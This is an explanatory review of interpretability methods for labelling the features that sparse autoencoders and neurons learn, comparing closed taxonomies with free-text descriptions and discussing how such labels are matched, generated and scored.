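# Closed taxonomies and open-ended descriptions for the features that neural networks learn

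## What is a learned feature, and what are the two ways to describe one?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what goes on inside a trained neural network. Much of its recent work breaks a network's internal activity into features. A feature is a property of the input or output, such as a language, a topic or a mistake in code, that researchers think the network represents. The methods used to find features don't name them, so a person or a program has to say what each one is. This labeller can either pick a category from a list drawn up in advance or write a description in ordinary words. Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they sort brain cells into types, and they have argued about it for longer.

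### Activations and sparse autoencoders

Most of this research concerns language models. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. This list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. In some layers each number is the output of a single neuron, and the obvious way to read the network would be to work out what makes each neuron fire.

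Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which was an early problem for that plan. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an older image model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each feature its own combination of neurons, which amounts to a direction in activation space. These combinations overlap, so each neuron takes part in many features, but the overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are present at once. Superposition remains the standard motivation for what follows, although Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers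 misread the classic evidence for it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

If features are directions, an activation vector should be roughly a sum of a few of them, each multiplied by a strength. Researchers can observe the sum but know neither the directions nor the strengths. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that estimates both. The version below comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength for each of its units:

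$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers that unit $i$ acquires in training, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. A unit therefore stays at zero unless $\mathbf{x}$ points far enough in the direction that the unit detects. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

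$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that unit $i$ adds when it is active, $\mathbf{c}$ is a constant offset, and $F$, the number of units, is much larger than the number of dimensions of $\mathbf{x}$. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small on average over many activations:

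$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every active unit in proportion to its strength, and $\lambda$ sets the price. (The length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ appears in it because training could otherwise dodge the charge with tiny strengths and very long directions.)

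A simplified case shows the trade-off. Suppose every unit but one is already set, the remaining unit's direction has length one, and an amount $r$ of the activation along that direction is still unexplained. If the unit has strength $a$, the loss is $(r-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = r - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $r$ is below $\lambda/2$. The penalty thus switches off units that would explain too little. It also makes the remaining strengths somewhat too small, which is one reason for later variants. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google's release of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, penalizes the number of active units regardless of their strength. Other designs keep only the strongest 50 or 100 units for each token and set the rest to zero.

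Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. On average fewer than 300 units were active on a given token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the units in the largest SAE never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves nearly 12 million to label.

### Latents and features

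Nothing in the loss refers to meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which does not guarantee that the result recovers any particular structure. It therefore helps to have separate words for what training produces and what researchers hope it has found.

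Papers differ in what they call a "feature". Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues use the word for the units of the SAE. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknowns, does the same and reserves "concept" for what a natural-language description picks out. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in a different paper titled *Position*, use "feature" for any subspace of a representation, with or without a meaning. McDougall and colleagues use the clearest convention, which *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) also follows: a *latent* is a unit that the SAE has learned, and a *feature* is the property that the latent is supposed to track. An SAE's dictionary is its full set of latents, with their directions.

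Latents exist by construction and anyone can list them, but features are hypotheses. A label is a claim that a latent corresponds to a particular feature, and it can be wrong in small ways. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a latent that is most active on the English phrase "living room" and does not fire on French. The latent may track rooms or a piece of English vocabulary, and labeling it "living rooms" assumes the former.

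### Two kinds of label

A closed taxonomy is a list of categories, fixed before labelling starts, from which every label must come. An open-ended description is a free-text account of what a latent responds to or does. A language model now usually writes it after seeing examples. The snippets below are invented, but they closely resemble what a browser of real latents shows, with the word that activates the latent marked and the activation strength beside it.

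| Text, with the activating words in italics | Activation |
|---|---|
| got to the check-in desk and found my passport had *expired* in March | 9.1 |
| the site went down because nobody renewed the certificate before it *lapsed* | 8.4 |
| a reminder that your gym membership *ran out* on the 30th | 7.7 |
| the yoghurt at the back of the fridge was well past its *use-by* date | 2.0 |
| her new passport is valid until 2031 | 0 |

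Suppose the closed taxonomy has eight categories: people and organisations, places, time and quantity, law and government, business, computing, emotion, and grammar and punctuation. Passports fit law and government, the certificate fits computing, and the gym fits business. Time and quantity is probably the least bad choice for the latent as a whole. With that label, an analyst can count the share of a dictionary's latents in the category, compare it with the share in another model, and check how often two labellers agree. But the same label also covers a latent that fires on "Tuesday" and another that fires on "three dozen", and it doesn't mention documents or expiry.

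A free-text label might read "words saying that a document, certificate or subscription has expired". This is far more informative, and it predicts that the latent should fire on "my visa is no longer valid" but not on a passport with years left before it expires. But a second labeller might write "loss of validity", and a program that compares wording would count the two labels as different kinds of latent. The description also leaves out the yoghurt. Widening it to "things past their date" would include the yoghurt but would not explain why the latent activates only weakly on it. Neither label records how the active latent affects the model's output, which may need a separate label.

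Discussions of taxonomies for latents often conflate this choice of wording with two others. One is how to arrange the labels, which can form a flat list or a hierarchy. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "tennis racket" sitting under "tennis". Some of the methods it reviews look for a hierarchy in a finished dictionary, for instance by checking which latents fire together, while others impose one during training through nested dictionaries. Such methods can show that one latent belongs above another without naming either, so a hierarchy is compatible with free-text labels.

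The remaining choice is when to assign the labels. Most labelling happens after training. For example, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives a taxonomy of latents that fire on a large share of all tokens, including a class for those that track position in the text. *AlignSAE* (2025) instead assigns labels during training. It reserves one latent for each of six types of relation and adds a term to the loss that trains the matching latent to be active.

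*TaxoSAE* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also builds in a hierarchy. It stacks one SAE per level of a small animal taxonomy and trains the latent for "mammal" to be active whenever the latent for "cow" is. A flat design given the same higher-level labels matched the stack at identifying which concept a question was about, but its levels were consistent with one another in 0% of cases, compared with 100% for the stack. Both designs used the same labels, so the difference must come from how the labels were arranged. Only a small fraction of the latents are named, since the taxonomy has 26 entries and each of the three levels also contains 10,000 latents with no assigned meaning.

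### What people use the labels for

Most of these choices matter only because there are too many latents for people to examine, so in practice they rely on the labels. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of SAEs for the Qwen family of models, includes dictionaries of 80,000 latents for each of the 64 layers of one model, more than five million in all. A person who examined one a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need over forty years to get through them.

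Labels are most commonly used for search. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, lets visitors search the written explanations for those of Gemma 3. Counting and comparing require more uniform labels. The data-analysis toolkit in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts with free-text labels and sorts them into a closed taxonomy with two categories. A language model marks each label "yes" or "no" according to whether it names a specific concept, topic, object or style, to filter out latents for grammar and formatting. Auditors use labels to look for behaviour that a model's developers did not intend or did not disclose. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of retrained models with those of the originals and found that this helped to expose hidden behaviours. They studied neurons,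 but they chose which ones to examine partly from automated descriptions, as an auditor of latents would.

Mistakes in the labels affect all of this. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a latent that separates Italian items from others with a score of 0.989, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Its automated description is "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone searching the descriptions for Italy would miss it.

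### Four standards of comparison

The most basic standard for a scheme is coverage, meaning how many of the latents it can name. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, a study of an image generator, separates naming a given latent from finding the latents for a given concept, and considers the second more important because people often want to remove a specific concept from a model. A taxonomy can do well at one task and badly at the other. For example, adding a category called "other" gives every latent a label but doesn't help someone find the latents for expired passports.

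Granularity is how finely the scheme divides things. "Time and quantity" is coarse, "expired documents" is fine, and "expired passports" is finer still. No level is right for every dictionary, partly because larger dictionaries tend to replace one latent with several narrower ones (feature splitting), and partly because a general latent may fail to fire where a more specific one fires instead (feature absorption).

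Stability means that the same latents, and so the same labels, would appear again if someone retrained the SAE, trained a larger one, or moved to another model. Coarse labels may seem more stable than the latents they describe, because two dictionaries could each contain a few hundred latents about time without sharing any.

Finally, expressiveness is how much of what the latent actually does a label can describe. Free text is more expressive than a closed list, but it has limits. Joshi and colleagues argue that a description may predict when a latent fires without establishing what role it plays in the model's computation. They also suggest that models may contain structure for which people have no word yet. A closed list has no entry for a property that its makers never thought of, whereas a free description can at least approximate it indirectly, though this risks forcing a familiar idea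 onto something unfamiliar.

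## How are features matched to a fixed vocabulary?

A program that assigns categories automatically needs examples of each category as well as its name. Researchers usually take inputs that someone has already labelled, record which of them activate a latent, and choose the category whose examples best match those inputs. They first developed most of these methods for neurons in image models, some of them years before SAEs came into use. The methods also work for latents because a latent, like a neuron, produces a number for every input.

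### Labelled regions of images

The basic method comes from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). Its vocabulary is the set of labels in Broden, a collection of images assembled from several existing datasets. Most of the images have pixel-level labels for objects, parts and materials, while scene and texture labels apply to whole images. Broden has 584 classes of object, 468 of scene and 234 of part, but only 47 of texture, 32 of material and 11 of colour. One pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

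Each unit of these image networks scans the whole picture and produces a grid of activations, one for each location. Network Dissection first finds the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the dataset. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and keeps the region $M$ that lies above this level. For each concept $c$, it compares $M$ with $L_c$, the region that has the label, using their intersection over union (IoU), with both areas summed over the images $x$:

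$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum_x |M(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The intersection over union (IoU) is 0 if the regions never overlap and 1 if they always coincide. The method tests every unit against 1,197 concepts and keeps the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU is above 0.04.

That minimum IoU is low, since two regions of equal size reach it if they share 8% of their area. But the activation threshold keeps scores low too. If a concept fills 5% of the pixels and the unit's region covers only 0.5%, the IoU can't go much above 0.1, even if the whole region falls on the concept. Bau and colleagues found that changing the minimum IoU changed how many units counted as detectors but not how networks ranked against one another, so the scores are probably more reliable for comparing networks than for confirming a single label.

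Human raters also judged the labels. They saw 15 image patches that strongly activated a unit and said whether a phrase described most of them. For units in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, against 91% of labels that humans had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. Early layers respond mainly to colours and textures, for which Broden has few words. A unit gets a low score if it tracks something recognisable that Broden lacks or if it tracks nothing in particular, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

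Bau and colleagues also tested whether any direction in activation space would match some concept. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with random mixtures of those units (a rotation, which loses no information), and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The matches therefore depend on something specific to the network's own units, not just on having 1,197 concepts to choose from.

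### A word list instead of outlines

To add a concept to Broden, someone has to outline it in a set of images. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoided this work by using CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors and places an image close to a text that describes it. Their method has three steps:

1. CLIP scores every image in a collection against every word in a list.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the program records a neuron's average activation on each one.
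3. The program chooses the word whose scores best fit the neuron's activations. The measure of fit rewards words that CLIP finds likely for the most activating images and marks down words that it finds likely for images in general.

The standard list is the 20,000 most common English words. Every label has to come from this list, so in this report's terms it is a closed taxonomy with 20,000 categories and no hierarchy. Oikarinen and Weng call the resulting concepts open-ended, and the list is easy to change.

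One test of the method used the output layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for a known class. The table gives the average similarity in meaning between the chosen label and the true class name, as measured by a model that compares phrases.

| Word list | Similarity to the true name |
|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| 3,000 words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 words | 0.53 |
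| The classifier's own class names | 0.97 |

The neurons and images were the same in every row, so the improvement must come from the vocabulary. When it contains the correct labels, the method is almost always right, which suggests that most errors in the other rows come from missing labels. Output neurons are an easy case, though. For 500 randomly chosen neurons, Oikarinen and Weng judged the description a good match 65.5% of the time.

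When both methods used Broden's images and concepts to label another classifier's output neurons, CLIP-Dissect named 58% correctly without the outlines, while Network Dissection named 44% correctly with them. But CLIP-Dissect loses information about location because it averages each neuron's activation over the whole image. This can make a neuron for wheels hard to distinguish from a neuron for cars, since both would be active on many of the same photographs.

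A procedure that picks the best match from a list returns a word even when no word on the list is right. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, object that such methods depend on the user to anticipate the possible concepts. They propose a test that generates images of the labeled concept and of its siblings, such as other dog breeds if the label is "corgi", and computes how often the neuron is more active on the labeled concept. Suppose the neuron labeled "corgi" actually tracks golden retrievers. The label may do well against images of animals other than dogs, because the neuron is inactive on all of them, but comparing it with other breeds makes the mistake obvious.

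### Combinations of concepts

Combining the words already in a vocabulary can fill some of its gaps. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection with the operators AND, OR and NOT. A neuron's explanation becomes a formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The formula picks out a region of each image, so its IoU can be computed as it is for a single concept.

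Mu and Andreas used beam search because there are far too many formulas to try them all. With their 1,105 concepts and three ways of attaching each new one, there are about 12 billion formulas of length three, counting different orders separately. The program scores all single concepts and keeps the best ten, extends each of these with every concept in every permitted way, keeps the best ten results, and repeats this up to a length of ten. It can miss a better formula if the shorter formulas leading to it score too low to be kept. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces beam search with a search that is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU.

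Mu and Andreas applied the method to 512 units of a network that recognises scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Part of this rise is automatic, because the best such formula can't score lower than the best single concept. But some formulas clearly correct a wrong label. Network Dissection labels one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The longer formula for that unit includes pitches, courts and baseball fields, excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17.

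"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" also reports a manual inspection of 128 units. In 69% of them, the formula described a meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. About a third of the meaningful units had formulas whose words seemed to have nothing in common. For example, the unit labeled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, a concept that Broden doesn't have. The formula finds many of the right regions but doesn't name the feature, so a person has to look at the images to understand it.

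The same study included a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The concepts used to describe its neurons were parts of speech, the 2,000 most common words in the data, and the degree of word overlap between the two sentences. One neuron was active when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, and it made the answer "contradiction" more likely. The better a formula fitted a neuron, the less accurate the model was when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). The image network showed a weaker relation in the opposite direction (0.31). Mu and Andreas explain the language model's result by arguing that any rule simple enough to state with these concepts is too simple for the task, so a good match does not show that the network is doing something sensible.

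The IoU scores so far concern only a neuron's highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides the activations into several ranges and searches for a formula for each. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) also does this, with five ranges, but doesn't need people to outline the concepts by hand. The user types a list of concepts, and a segmentation model that accepts arbitrary words marks where each one appears. A beam search then looks for the best formula of up to three concepts.

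On a scene network for which human outlines also exist, the model's outlines and the human ones led to similar scores. For the highest activations, the IoU was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with the human ones. But the two versions shared only 56% of their concepts in that range, often because they labeled much the same thing with different words, such as "CD player" and "video player".

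A classifier of bird species was a harder test. No suitable outlines of birds were available, so the older method had to use a dataset of everyday scenes. It labelled one unit "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, eight times the original cut-off, although the network was never trained to recognise pool tables. With a list of concepts suited to birds, the new method gave more sensible labels. In a study with 100 participants, its explanations scored 4.30 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 1.51 for the older method.

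Users can also revise the list after seeing the results. One unit had the label "trade name, brand name" but seemed to respond to shops, which were not on the list. After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the search included them and the IoU rose. If a user adds a word that fits worse than the existing label, the label stays the same.

### Several latents for one concept

The methods above start from a unit and look for a concept. A search that starts from a concept often finds several latents, because a dictionary may divide one concept among them.

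Suppose that 500 images in a collection show a striped belly. Latent A fires on 200 images, and 150 of these show one. Its precision, the share of its firings that are correct, is 150/200 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of striped bellies that it finds, is 150/500 = 0.30. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ so that a low value of either pulls the result down:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

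For latent A this is 0.43. Its IoU, counted in images rather than pixels, is 0.27, because 150 of the 550 images with the label or the activation have both. The two scores always put single candidates in the same order, so the choice between them matters little for ranking.

Latent B fires on 250 other images, 200 of them correctly. A third latent, C, is almost a copy of B and fires only where B does.

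| Latents | Images they fire on | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| B | 250 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| C | 240 | 190 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| B or C | 250 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| A or B | 450 | 350 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Latents B and C have the highest individual scores, but together they score no higher than B alone. Adding A, the weakest of the three, raises the score to 0.74.

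*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) introduced Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, a procedure that finds such complementary sets. It treats each latent as either on or off and selects the one that best matches the label, here B. It then removes the 200 striped bellies that B has found and compares the other latents with the remaining 300. A finds 150 of these and scores 0.60, while C finds none, so the procedure adds A next. It stops when another latent would not improve the F1 of the whole set, or when the set reaches a maximum size, normally three.

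One refinement is to select latents by $F_{0.5}$, a variant of the score that gives precision more weight than recall. Under F1, a broad latent that fires on 900 images, 400 of them correctly, scores 0.57 and would be selected first, ahead of B. Its 500 errors would then stay in the set, so the final F1 could not exceed 0.67 even if later latents found every missing belly without a mistake. Under $F_{0.5}$, the broad latent scores 0.49 and B scores 0.67, so B is selected first.

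Klotz and colleagues tested the procedure on SAEs of four designs, with 128 to 4,096 latents, trained on the outputs of two image models. Their vocabularies were 312 attributes of birds and 80 kinds of everyday object. Sets of up to three latents consistently matched the labels better than single latents did, but much less well than a classifier trained directly on the image model's output. The model therefore contains much information about these attributes that no small set of latents captures.

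### What a match establishes

A match shows that a latent and a label coincide on a particular collection of inputs. This can happen by chance, and a larger dictionary makes chance matches more likely. Klotz and colleagues measured this effect with an untrained SAE with random weights. Its scores rose steadily with the number of latents, so they subtract its scores from those of trained SAEs of the same size. They also ran some existing measures of interpretability on the untrained SAE. None reliably distinguished it from the trained ones, and one rated it higher.

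Another possible reason is that the latent tracks something that usually accompanies the concept. In one dictionary, the best match for "sports ball" was a latent whose top four images all related to tennis, including one with no ball in it. More labelled photographs of the same kind would not expose the problem, because balls and tennis courts would still appear together.

Klotz and colleagues therefore edited images to change a single attribute. An image generator turned a bird's plain breast spotted while keeping its pose and background, or removed an umbrella from a street scene. After checks, 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes remained. If the matches are right, the latents for "spotted" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off. The score is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the second. For the everyday scenes,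 where objects only disappear, the score measures only how often the latents for the missing object switch off. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

For the bird attributes, SAEs with better matches generally did better on the edited images. For everyday objects there was almost no such relation, and with single latents it was negative. The number of latents explains much of the difference. Larger dictionaries tended to match the labels better, but beyond roughly 500 to 1,000 latents their response to the edits often got worse, and Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate sizes are best. However, one design kept improving up to 2,048 latents on everyday scenes, and the decline was mostly milder with the second image model. These dictionaries are also tiny compared with those used for language models, so the result is a reason to be cautious about match scores as dictionaries grow, but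 it doesn't show what size to use.

The edits have weaknesses too. A blind review suggested that about 10% of the bird pairs that passed the automatic check were faulty. Latents for attributes that nobody had edited changed state in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for everyday scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but 21% is high for a test of selectivity. Some mismatches are due to the labels. For example, the latents for "orange upperparts" also fired on birds with orange underparts, which counts as an error under the dataset's labels even though the latents had detected orange plumage.

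Klotz and colleagues describe the test as causal, and it does show that changing the image changes the latent. It doesn't show that the image model uses the latent, which could follow a concept perfectly and still have no effect on what the model does next. Testing that requires changing the latent or unit itself and observing the output. Bau and colleagues took up this question for their units in a 2020 follow-up.

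### Building the vocabulary in

Researchers can train latents to match a list instead of searching a finished dictionary for ones that do. *AlignSAE* does this with its reserved latents. Ordinary SAE training first gives the dictionary a stable form, and a second stage then adds three loss terms. The first activates the latent that matches the concept. The second penalises correlation between the reserved latents and the free ones, to stop the concept from leaking into the rest of the dictionary. The third trains the reserved latents to predict the answer to the question.

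The main experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and questions about 1,000 invented people, such as where they were born or which university they attended. Turning off the latent for one relation and turning on the latent for another made the model answer a different question about the same person, as intended, in 94.8% of cases. In a comparable SAE without the extra terms, no single latent captured any of the six relations distinctly.

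TaxoSAE, the stack of SAEs by Guo and colleagues, adds levels to this design. Its animal taxonomy groups 18 animals into six classes, such as mammals and insects, and groups the classes into vertebrates and invertebrates. A second taxonomy has 18 biographical relations in six groups under three broader headings. Only the first SAE, at the level of single animals or relations, takes the language model's activations as input. Each later SAE takes the reconstruction from the one before it.

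Training questions have labels only at the lowest level, so the method computes a target for the next level by adding up the probabilities that the first SAE assigns to the members of each class. If that SAE assigns 0.40 to "cow", 0.20 to "antelope", 0.05 to "bat" and 0.30 to "eagle", the total is 0.65 for mammals and 0.30 for birds, so the second SAE learns to activate "mammal".

Guo and colleagues compared TaxoSAE with latents matched to the same concepts in ordinary SAEs. The base model was again GPT-2, further trained on the relevant facts and the hierarchy. The gains were largest for general concepts. When a question concerned a group of relations, such as "place of birth", TaxoSAE identified the broader heading correctly 92.0% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the best alternative. Swapping one group for another changed the model's answers as intended in 41.8% of cases, compared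 with 16.3%. For individual relations, building in the vocabulary made little difference to swaps (84.7% against 81.8%).

The animal taxonomy gave weaker results. Swapping one class for another succeeded in 27.6% of cases, barely more than the 25.5% for the best alternative, and the top level did no better than chance on questions about vertebrates or invertebrates in general. When the biographical experiment was repeated on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer small model, the advantage remained but swaps succeeded less often.

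These experiments provide evidence that matching can't, because they change a latent and observe the model's answers. When Guo and colleagues suppressed a latent, accuracy on its own questions fell to 2% or less, while accuracy on all other questions stayed above 90%. The reserved latents therefore clearly affect the model's answers, but this doesn't show that the model itself organises its knowledge into such units. *AlignSAE* acknowledges that its one-to-one correspondence comes from the training objective and may not reflect the model's own structure.

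In a test with 24 animals outside the taxonomy, TaxoSAE put them in the right class for 63.9% of questions, compared with 26.0% for the matched latents and 16.7% for chance. At the lowest level, no latent was correct, and the design has no option for "none of these". Activations there were about half as strong as usual, but TaxoSAE still selected a latent most of the time, usually one for a close relative, such as cow for pigs and salamander for newts.

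The free latents, which make up most of the dictionary, encode the other information needed for reconstruction, and a penalty limits how much they track the named concepts. Without the penalty, the success rate for swapping groups of relations fell from 41.8% to 24.2%. After training, researchers still have to work out what the free latents represent.

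## How are free-text descriptions written and tested?

Language models now write most free-text descriptions. These descriptions are fluent even when they are wrong, so researchers have put much effort into scoring them.

### From human captions to language models

The first automatic method for image models was MILAN, which *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced. It represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. To train it, three people each described what these regions had in common, for about 20,000 neurons in seven models. One model then learned how likely a person is to write the description $d$ for a set of regions $E$, and another learned how likely people are to write $d$ for any neuron at all. MILAN searches for the description with the highest value of

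$$\log p(d\mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where $\lambda$ is 0.2. The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for some set of regions and "grass near animals" has 0.08. If people write "animals" for 5% of all neurons and "grass near animals" for 0.05%, the scores are −1.70 and −1.01, so the longer description wins. A neuron in a scene classifier does in fact respond to grass only when animals are nearby.

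MILAN's descriptions agreed better with human ones than Network Dissection's labels did on four networks left out of MILAN's training. On a measure of similarity in meaning, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 and Network Dissection 0.21 to 0.25. The comparison somewhat favours MILAN, because it was trained on human descriptions of neurons written in the same style. MILAN also made mistakes that a fixed list would rule out, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes, and sometimes gave vague descriptions like "similar color patterns".

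In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 instead of people to write the descriptions. They showed it texts that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and asked it for an explanation. A model then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. According to Feldhus and Kopf's 2025 survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. Researchers soon applied the same procedure, known as automated interpretation, to the latents of SAEs.

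### Writing a description

The usual pipeline runs a large collection of text through the model and records where each latent is active. It then gives a language model, called the explainer, some of the activating passages along with the activation strengths. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt, which contains the ten passages that activate the latent most strongly and instructions to describe what they share in one or two specific sentences, or to admit when the pattern is unclear.

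The description depends on which passages the explainer sees. With only the strongest ones, descriptions tend to be concise but miss what the latent does at lower activations. For example, the description of the latent for expired documents in the first section would leave out yoghurt. Passages from the whole range of activations would cover the yoghurt, but they can lead the explainer to write something too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compromises by using up to ten of the strongest passages and five from each quarter of the range. Two language models each write descriptions and test the other's on articles that neither saw when writing.

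### Scoring a description

Most scores measure how well a second model, the scorer, can predict the latent's behaviour from the description. They differ in what the scorer has to predict.

| Score | The scorer's task | A typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token | Expensive |
| Detection | Say which whole passages activate the latent | Easy if the other passages are unrelated |
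| Fuzzing | Say whether the marked tokens in a passage are the activating ones | Rewards naming the right words without the right context |
| Output test | Say which texts the model wrote while researchers amplified the latent | Says little about what activates the latent |

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposed detection and fuzzing as substitutes for simulation that need less compute. A latent is inactive on most tokens, so simulation mainly requires finding the few on which it is active, which is close to what fuzzing tests. A description that lists the right tokens but omits their context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection, so using both tests is more informative than using either alone.

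A small invented case shows how detection works. A scorer reads ten passages that activate the latent for expired documents and ten that don't. Given the description "words saying that a document, certificate or subscription has expired", it accepts eight of the activating passages, missing two about food, and rejects all the others. Balanced accuracy averages the two success rates:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{8}{10}+\tfrac{10}{10}\right)=0.90$$

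Random guessing scores 0.5. For yes-or-no answers, the score equals the AUC, another common measure. The next comparison introduces a vaguer description, "documents and subscriptions", and ten harder passages in which passports and memberships are still valid.

| Description | Activating passages accepted | Random passages accepted | Hard passages accepted | Score with random passages | Score with hard passages |
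|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A document, certificate or subscription has expired | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Documents and subscriptions | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

The random passages barely distinguish the descriptions, while the hard ones immediately show which description is vague. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds hard passages automatically by choosing ones where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active.

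### What free text adds

"Grass near animals" is hard to express even with the logical formulas of Mu and Andreas. Their formula "grass AND animal" would select pixels that are both at once, and there are practically none. Free text can also specify context. Feldhus and Kopf give the example of a component that is active when the prompt contains the phrase "come and go", which a category such as "verbs of motion" would reduce to a single word. Free text can state exceptions just as easily, as in "expired documents, but only weakly for food".

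A description can list several meanings, although explainers don't always notice them all. For example, one image neuron responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's description left out the cupcakes. A single category would have to leave out one or the other.

Free text can also describe a unit's effects on the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), the explainer receives both the inputs that activate a unit and the words that the unit promotes, and is prompted to write a sentence or two covering both. For example, a unit might activate on the names of American states and make the names of their capitals more likely. To express this, a taxonomy would need separate lists for inputs and outputs and a way to link them.

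Free-text descriptions can be more specific than categories, but Bills and colleagues found that explanations were often broad and generic. A description like that gives little more information than a category would.

### What a high score shows

A description can score well even when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted SAEs to the trained models and to versions with random weights, then had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score 100 latents from each SAE. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so no token had a consistent representation.

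In the larger models, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions were similar, while the control scored near chance. The trained and random versions differed more clearly in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

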